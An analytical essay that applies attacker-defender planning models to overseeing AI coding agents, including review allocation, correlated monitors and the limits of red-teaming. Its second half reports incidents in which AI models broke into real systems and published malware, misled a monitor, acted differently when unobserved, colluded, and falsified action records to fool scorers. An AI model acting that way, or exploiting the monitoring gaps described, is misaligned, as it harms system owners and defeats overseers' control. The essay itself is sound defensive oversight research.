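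The best defence against a mixture of two types of attacker can also be one that is best against neither type alone. DuBois, Peper and Albert (2023), in *Interdicting Attack Plans with Boundedly Rational Players and Multiple Attackers*, describe thieves who can steal a computer server by two routes. Without new security, the routes succeed with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.102, and the defender can afford one of three measures. Opportunists ignore the defences and take the route that was originally better, so a defender who expects only opportunists chooses the measure that weakens that route most. More strategic thieves anticipate that choice and take the other route, so a different measure is best against them. If 75% of the thieves are opportunists and 25% are strategic, the third measure is best, and a planner who computed only the best defence against each type would miss it.

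### Planning for a range of probabilities

When planners can't agree on one set of probabilities, they may still agree on limits. An uncertainty set contains every set of probabilities that the planner considers possible. Robust optimization then chooses the defence whose expected loss is smallest under the least favourable probabilities in that set. If $q_t$ is the probability of a strike at target t, Q is the uncertainty set and L(w, t) is the loss at target t under defence w, the problem is

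$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{q \in Q}\ \sum_t q_t\, L(w,t).$$

If Q contains a single estimate, this is ordinary average-case planning. If Q contains every possible set of probabilities, this is worst-case planning, because the least favourable set puts all the probability on the most damaging target.

Brown and Cox recommend this method for planners who don't know what the attacker can find out. In their example with two plans, the attacker's three possible levels of information form the uncertainty set. Guarding against B alone could lead to as many as 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leads to at most 144,000, so the robust choice is to split. The price of robustness is how much worse the robust choice does if the planner's original estimate was right. In this example, the planner originally estimated that the attacker would use B, and if so, splitting the defence leads to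 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding against B alone.

In the two-target game, suppose the planner's best estimate is that half of all strikes will be at each target, but the true share could be up to d percentage points higher or lower. If the guard is always at the first target, the worst case is that the second target's share is d points higher than estimated, which makes the expected loss 1 + 2d/100. This exceeds the 60–40 mix's expected loss of 1.2 when d is more than 10. A planner who thinks the estimate could be off by at most 5 points should therefore keep the fixed guard, while one who thinks it could be off by 15 should use the mix. Allowing for even larger errors doesn't change the choice, because the mix is already the best defence against the worst case, so the price of robustness stays at 0.2.

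The method can therefore save analysts from arguing about numbers that don't affect the decision, but they still have to decide how large the uncertainty set should be. If they base it on their own experts' estimates, an attacker may act on information that none of the experts had, and the true probabilities will then be outside the set. If they include everything conceivable, they are adopting worst-case planning without having to defend it.

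### Deriving the probabilities from the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the planner's probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object to the assumption in most game theory that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, because terrorists and governments try to hide these from each other. In their method, the planner assigns probability distributions to the attacker's aims and beliefs. A computer can then draw many possible attackers from these distributions and find the best attack for each. The share of simulated attackers who choose a given attack is its estimated probability.

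One example is a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. A hijacking would have a 0.1 probability of succeeding with marshals and a 0.8 probability without them. The government gives each outcome a score that includes the cost of the marshals.

| Policy | Score if a hijacking succeeds | Score if no hijacking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 |

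If the probability of an attempted hijacking is q, the average score is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without. The marshals are worth having only if q is above about 31%, so the decision depends on q, the hardest number to judge. To estimate it, Rios and Rios Insua consider two classes of terrorist, one of which tries to predict the government's decision by analysing the government's problem.

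This leads to a regress, which the two-target game illustrates. Suppose the attacker must act without seeing the guard, and the city does not know what probability he assigns to the guard being at the first target. If the city treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it will estimate a 60% chance that he strikes the first target, because he prefers that target whenever his probability is below 60%. The city's best reply is always to guard the first target, for an expected loss of 0.8. But an attacker who can reproduce this analysis will strike the second target and cause a loss of 2. If the city anticipates this and guards the second target, an attacker who thinks one step further will strike the first and cause a loss of 3.

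Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning until the planner has no more information about what the other side thinks, then use a neutral distribution and check how much the result depends on it. In this example, the result depends entirely on that distribution. The 60–40 mix loses 1.2 however many steps ahead the attacker thinks, so a planner who chooses it accepts the extra loss of 0.4 to avoid having to guess the number of steps. DuBois and colleagues cite evidence that most people don't think more than two or three steps ahead, which gives a planner some reason to stop there when the attackers are people.

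According to the 2023 National Academies report, adversarial risk analysis may work best with a few opponents whose goals and abilities the planner knows fairly well, such as a particular state. It would be harder to use against opportunistic terrorists, and it can take a lot of computation.

Screening shipping containers for radioactive material has been a test case for several of these methods. Merrick and McLay, in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, studied the screening decision after others had questioned the value of improving the US system. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, then applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same container examples. They found it difficult to judge directly how likely each attack is, particularly because the attacker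 adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and related methods divided this judgment into smaller ones and showed how the defender's actions changed the risk. This is a good reason to prefer them for explaining a decision, but it isn't evidence that they predict attacks more accurately, since the comparison used illustrative examples rather than records of real smuggling.

### When each approach is the better guide

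Average-case analysis works better for hazards that don't respond to the defence and for which the planner has reliable data. It also suits a defender, such as a customs service, that faces many small attacks, because the defender can see an underestimate in the results early enough to correct it.

Worst-case analysis is better when an opponent can study the defence before choosing, and when one success would do irreparable damage. In such cases, analysts can't correct their estimates from experience in time.

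The two approaches also suit different decisions about the same threat. Suppose the city already employs its guard and worries only about strategic attackers. The 60–40 mix is the best schedule whether the chance of an attack next year is 1% or 50%, because that chance multiplies the loss under every schedule equally. But the city needs to estimate that chance to decide whether to employ the guard at all. The mix reduces the loss from each attack from 3 to 1.2, so the guard reduces the expected annual loss by 0.9 if the chance of an attack is 50%, but by only 0.018 if it is 1%.

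Probabilistic risk assessment is still used despite criticism, partly because officials have to set such budgets. Homeland Security's science directorate was still using it, among other methods, for nuclear terrorism when the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* appeared in 2024. The same report advises analysts to identify how the parts of a scenario depend on each other. For example, reducing US vulnerabilities can change what adversaries do. This advice accepts much of what Brown and Cox had argued but keeps the use of probabilities.

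A planner who can't estimate p at all can combine the approaches by setting a limit on the worst-case loss and then minimising the average loss within it. In the two-target game, suppose the city can tolerate an expected loss of at most 1.5 from a strategic attacker. The best schedule within that limit guards the first target 75% of the time. The city then loses 1.125 on average to random strikes, compared with 1.2 under the 60–40 mix. It loses at most 1.5 on average to a strategic attacker, compared with 2 under the fixed guard.

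## Applying the model to the oversight of an AI system

Someone who oversees an AI model can also try to limit the worst-case loss while keeping the average loss low. The need is clearest in software development, where AI models write code faster than people can read it. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes two simple policies that both fail. If people review everything at the usual speed, the reviews use up all the time the AI model saved. If they review nothing, a regulated company can't show that anyone supervised the work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines where human control remained in a project where reading all the code wasn't realistic. Overseers who can't review every change have to decide which ones to review.

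### Translating the parts

Each part of an interdiction model has a rough equivalent in the oversight of an AI model that writes code.

| Part | Power grid | AI model that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| System | Generators, lines and their operator | The AI model, the software it changes and the staff who run that software |
| Value | Electricity delivered at low cost | Useful changes completed |
| Attack set | Lines and substations that saboteurs could hit | Harmful changes that the AI model could submit |
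| Attack budget | People or explosives | Harmful changes the AI model can submit before someone stops it |
| Protection | Hardened lines | Reviews, approval of critical actions, restricted access |
| Response | Rerouting power | Undoing a change, restoring a backup, withdrawing the AI model |

The overseer normally moves first by setting permissions and review rules before the AI model starts work. The model then acts, and it may know the rules from its instructions, from documents it can read or from seeing which of its earlier changes reviewers sent back. Oversight therefore has the defender-attacker form. If the loss also depends on how well the staff respond to a harmful change, oversight has the three-level form.

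Restricting access is the closest equivalent to hardening. A model without permission to change the payment system can't damage it directly, however convincing its code looks. Reviewing its code only makes a harmful change less likely to get through.

### Twenty reviews for a hundred changes

Suppose an AI model submits 100 code changes a day. Ten are critical, such as changes to the login system, and a bad one does 50 units of harm if it gets through. The other 90 are routine, and a bad one does 2. The overseer has 20 reviews a day, and each catches a bad change with probability 0.8. If $h_i$ is the harm from change i and $n_i$ the number of independent reviews it gets, the overseer's problem is

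$$\min_{n}\ \max_i\ h_i \times 0.2^{\,n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum_i n_i \le 20.$$

The loss is an average over chance in the review, and it assumes the model puts its one bad change where that average is highest. The last column of the table shows the average loss if the bad change is instead an honest mistake, equally likely to be any of the 100 changes.

| Plan | Loss from a bad critical change (the worst case) | Loss from a bad routine change | Average loss from an honest mistake |
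|---|---|---|---|
| 20 changes chosen at random | 42 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Each critical change once, plus ten random routine changes | 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Each critical change twice, independently | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Each critical change twice, by reviewers who miss the same things | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |

With random reviews, any change has a 20% chance of being reviewed and a 16% chance that a reviewer catches it, which leaves 84% of the 50. Reviewing each critical change twice leaves 4%. No plan with 20 reviews can do better in the worst case, because at least one of the ten critical changes gets no more than two reviews on average. Varying the number at random doesn't help, since each extra review prevents less harm than the one before.

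The overseer could publish this plan without weakening it. With only 15 reviews, the overseer could review each critical change once and pick five at random for a second review, which limits the expected loss to 6, but it would have to keep the choice of those five secret. If the model knew which five, it would use one of the others and the loss would be 10.

The double-review plan is also the best one against honest mistakes, so the overseer doesn't have to decide whether the model is scheming. The best plans against scheming and against mistakes would differ if routine changes were more than five times as likely as critical ones to contain a mistake. An overseer worried only about mistakes would then move some reviews to the routine changes, because a second review of a bad critical change prevents 8 units of harm on average and a first review of a bad routine change prevents 1.6.

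The response can matter as much as the reviews. Suppose the staff keep backups, and restoring one reduces the harm from a bad critical change from 50 to 15. Reviewing each critical change once then limits the loss to 3, almost as low as the loss with two reviews and no backups, and leaves the overseer ten reviews for other work. A planner who left the response out of the model would overlook this option.

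### Reviewers who miss the same things

A second review reduces the expected loss much less if the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first. Let m be the probability that the second reviewer misses a bad critical change that the first one missed. The expected loss is 50 × 0.2 × m = 10m. This loss is 2 if the reviewers err independently, 6 if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, and 10 if the second misses all of it.

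*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human code review, but acknowledges that a reviewing model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may have the same blind spots. It recommends using several independent reviewing agents, potentially based on different models.

Different models may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors, also a Claude model, would have accepted this explanation and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without Mythos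 5's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A second monitor that read the same explanation might have added very little.

Human reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. They approved more of it as they gained experience, while approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period. The study couldn't establish whether the reviewers had become careless or the agents' code had improved. If carelessness reduced each review's catch rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the worst-case loss with two independent reviews would rise from 2 to 8.

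The figure of 0.8 may also be too high. An overseer would probably estimate it from a sample of known bad changes, but a scheming model would submit the kind that reviewers are worst at spotting. If each review catches only half of those changes, two independent reviews leave a loss of 12.5. A worst-case calculation therefore needs the lowest catch rate for any change in the attack set, which can be far below the average. In three of Anthropic's incidents, one automated safeguard would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the model's actions.

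### Where the comparison with a power grid fails

Saboteurs don't generate electricity, so a grid planner loses nothing by keeping them out. The AI model is both the possible attacker and the source of the useful work. An overseer who only wanted to minimise harm would never use it, because an unused model submits no bad changes. The overseer's problem is closer to

$$\max_{w}\ \big[\, B(w) - p\,V(w) \,\big],$$

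where B(w) is the value of the work the model does under oversight plan w, V(w) is the worst-case loss, and p is the probability that the model tries to cause it. Reviews and restrictions reduce V, but they may also reduce B by slowing the work down.

Suppose a day's changes are worth 30 units. With random reviews, V is 42, and using the model is worthwhile only if p is below 71%. With two independent reviews of each critical change, using it is worthwhile even if the model is certain to try to cause harm. But if a bad critical change could do a million units of harm, the same two reviews would leave an expected loss of 40,000, and p would have to be below 0.075%. An overseer who can't justify such a low estimate has to restrict the model or stop using it.

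A partial restriction may be enough. In the original example, people could write the ten critical changes themselves and leave the 90 routine ones to the model. If the people make no bad changes, the worst-case loss from one bad change is 2 without any reviews, the same as with double review. This saves time if people can write the ten changes faster than they can review them twice.

The second difficulty is that nobody can list everything an AI model might do, whereas an analyst could list every connection in the Soviet railway. Software changes can also combine in ways that a list of separate changes doesn't capture. Suppose two routine changes do 2 units of harm each alone but 50 together. The double-review plan checks neither, so the real worst-case loss is 50. The same happens if the overseer labels a single dangerous change as routine. In that case, even random reviews would do better,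 with a loss of 42.

In Anthropic's most serious incident, a model took an action that its instructions gave little reason to expect. It was told to break into a fictional company's system and that there was no internet access. The model did have access, and it eventually published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside machines installed it. An analyst who had based the attack set on the instructions would have left out every action that requires the internet.

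It is safer to base the attack set on access and assume that the model might do anything its accounts and connections allow. This covers actions that nobody has thought of, but only if the restrictions work. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error had left a connection open. Isolation can also fail without such an error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

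### An attack budget that depends on the overseer

Grid planners usually treat the attack budget as a fact about the attacker, such as the number of saboteurs. An AI model can keep submitting bad changes until someone stops it, so its budget depends on what the overseer does after catching one. If the overseer rejects the change but keeps using the model as before, the model can keep trying indefinitely.

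Suppose instead that the overseer withdraws the model as soon as a reviewer catches a bad change. If each bad change gets through with probability s, an average of s/(1 − s) get through before one is caught. The table shows the expected total harm if the model keeps trying and uses whichever kind of change does the most damage. In the first two plans, the overseer decides independently for each change whether to review it, with the same probabilities as before.

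| Plan | One bad change | Repeated bad changes, until a reviewer catches one |
|---|---|---|
| Every change has a one-in-five chance of review | 42 | 262.5 |
| Each critical change once, and a one-in-nine chance for each routine change | 10 | 20.5 |
| Each critical change twice, independently | 2 | No limit |

The plan that is best against a single bad change is the worst against repeated ones, because it never checks routine changes. The model could do 180 units of harm every day without a reviewer catching it. Occasional reviews of routine changes hardly affect the loss from a single bad change, but they limit how long the model can keep doing harm.

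Honest models make mistakes too. One that errs in one change in 1,000 submits a bad change about every ten days, so an overseer who withdrew it after the first would soon lose a useful model. But an overseer who always accepted the explanation of an honest mistake would give a scheming model an unlimited attack budget.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) describes auditing as a Stackelberg game with one leader and many followers, and notes that in security games, inspection doesn't require more resources when there are more attackers. For example, a guard at a station protects it against any number of people. By contrast, if a company runs a thousand copies of an AI model, each copy produces its own work to check. However, copies of the same model are likely to have similar tendencies, so catching one misbehaving gives the overseer a reason to investigate or withdraw them all.

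### Unseen damage and absent attackers

Damage by an AI model may stay hidden for much longer than a power line failure, which a grid operator usually notices within moments. This delay makes the response far less valuable, as with the secretly cut route in the earlier example. The backups in the code example would reduce the harm to 15 only if somebody noticed the bad change in time to use them. Anthropic did not discover one of its four incidents, from January 2026, until August, because its first search had missed some relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

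Terrorists exist, even if nobody knows which targets they will choose, but a particular AI model may have no hidden aims, in which case there is also no attacker. In the code example, the same plan was best against both a scheming model and honest mistakes. When the best plans differ, the overseer has to estimate whether p is above the break-even probability.

### What red-teaming can prove

A red team tests an AI model or its oversight by playing the attacker and looking for ways to cause harm. Like any other incomplete search, red teaming gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the team may not have tried the worst attack.

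Tests on randomly chosen tasks can put an upper limit only on a model's average rate of misbehavior, provided the model behaves the same way after the test. If a model behaves well on 300 random tasks, the tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 1% of tasks of that kind. But a model that would misbehave on one task in 100,000, perhaps the most damaging one, has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 such tests.

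Unlike a power line, an AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in the test may not continue afterwards. Harmful behaviour in a test may not carry over either. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in simulations, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings weren't real. The tests show that the models can behave this way in a simulation, but not that they would do so in a situation they considered real.

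Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a test can miss. When Anthropic released the model, it announced that the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, also described the two as roughly comparable. After the incidents, Anthropic tested both models on simulated security exercises that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

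Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never used an exercise that combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises, but expects that other gaps remain. The absolute percentages should be read with caution because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The difference between the two models is more informative, since the earlier tests had found them so similar.

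An upper limit on the worst case requires an argument that covers every action the model can take. If a model can spend money only from an account with an enforced daily limit of $1,000, it can't spend more than $1,000 a day, whatever its objective. The overseer can verify this limit without predicting the model's behaviour. But the limit covers only money spent from that account, and no similarly simple limit exists for the harm that a flaw in widely used software might do.

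### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose applying the games used for the airport and harbour schedules to three stages in the life of an AI model. The first stage is training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a few dishonest raters could corrupt the result. In the proposed game, the attacker chooses which ratings to corrupt and the defender chooses which to check. Kim and colleagues accept that attackers won't know the whole checking plan, but point out that raters can often learn parts of it, such as whose work is checked. They therefore treat planning for an informed attacker as a cautious design principle, and recommend some randomness in the checks.

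The second stage is evaluation before release, although Kim and colleagues would continue it during use. An organisation has to divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine. The organisation uses the game to decide how much effort each field gets, and the reviewers then use red-teaming and other methods within their field.

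The third stage is deployment. A company with several AI models of different cost and reliability decides which one to use for each task. An "attack" is either a malicious request or a model failure, and the company assumes that failures will occur where its protection is weakest.

Kim and colleagues deliberately avoid attributing agency to the AI model and focus on the people and institutions around it. The attacker is a dishonest rater, a malicious user or nature, which represents the worst possible failure. They mention scheming as a risk and suggest that their three games could help allocate resources for AI control, but none of them includes the AI model as a player that studies its overseers.

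This avoids having to specify what an AI model wants, but it leaves out the most difficult case, in which the model can recognise when it is being tested. A guard protects an underground station by being there, whereas reviewers who test a model on medical questions protect patients only if the model later behaves as it did in the test. If the model can recognise the test, assigning more reviewers to medicine may achieve little, and a game that treats reviewed fields as protected would overstate the benefit.

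The training proposal fits the method best because the attackers are people, the ratings form a finite list, and an auditor can recheck a suspicious rating. The defender would still have to estimate how much each corrupted rating harms the finished model, which Kim and colleagues list among the main challenges. For deployment, they acknowledge that the range of tasks is open-ended, failures may be subtle or delayed, and the payoffs can change quickly. They also note that human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and that no common framework yet describes them all. The code example avoids these problems only because it assumes the numbers 50, 2 and 0.8.

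The paper by Kim and colleagues appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains no experiments. Its evidence that the method works comes from physical security, where the available studies don't establish how many attacks the schedules prevented. Kim and colleagues call for test environments that reproduce the behaviour of real AI systems.

### What the 2026 evidence suggests about the opponent

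Developers' documents give some indication of whether a scheming model is a realistic opponent. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, and rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, it corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, reported no new concerning alignment properties.

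Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. By mid-August it had raised its general estimate from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

These ratings are a company's judgments of its own products. They are also words without numbers, like the "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, so an overseer can't compare them with a break-even probability. If "low" means one in 100, the overseer might choose a different plan than if it means one in 10,000.

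The September assessment is more useful because it describes what the models did. All four incidents happened in security exercises from one outside partner, where a faulty configuration had left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes none would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models kept trying to complete their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making it impossible, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

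These incidents don't look like a scheming model searching for the place where it could do the most harm, but the configuration error doesn't fully explain them either. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September after finding that the models had read evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task.

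The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. When replays made the signs more obvious, it acknowledged more often that the systems might be real, but its actions didn't change significantly. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% compared with 13%). Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

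Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so not every incident in 2026 began with a configuration error.

Other developers' models have also concealed their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions.

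The falsifications METR found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out having missed larger ones. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive not people but the software they expected to score their work. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives but less so about oversight, because companies increasingly rely on software to check what AI models do.

In both companies' incidents, the agents were trying to complete a task or get a good score, not to maximise harm, and they caused harm when it helped. This suggests that the basic attacker-defender model describes such agents poorly. Games in which the two sides value targets differently are a closer match. An overseer who expects agents like these should look for tasks where breaking the rules is the easiest way to succeed, which may not be the tasks where a bad action would do the most damage.

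Impossible tasks are an obvious place to start. The early Opus 4.6 had made its own exercise impossible, and METR found that many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given tasks with no valid solution. Letting a model give up is an easy way to protect against this kind of behaviour. A clear reminder of the permitted scope is another, at least briefly. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped at once in 90% of cases when such a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Neither measure would help much against a model that was secretly trying to cause harm.

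A simple failure rate would not have predicted the incidents well. The first three involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. In Anthropic's later simulations of an impossible exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic designed the simulations to provoke such actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an average over ordinary runs is clearly a poor guide to what a model will do in unusual conditions.

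The worst-case assumption therefore has little support in the Anthropic evidence, and only partial support in METR's, as a prediction of what these models will do. It is still useful for setting limits, because a restriction that holds against a determined opponent also holds against a reckless one. Verifying that a test environment is isolated is worthwhile whether a model is scheming or reckless. Withdrawing a useful model after its first bad change is harder to justify without an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming, and the published ratings don't provide one.
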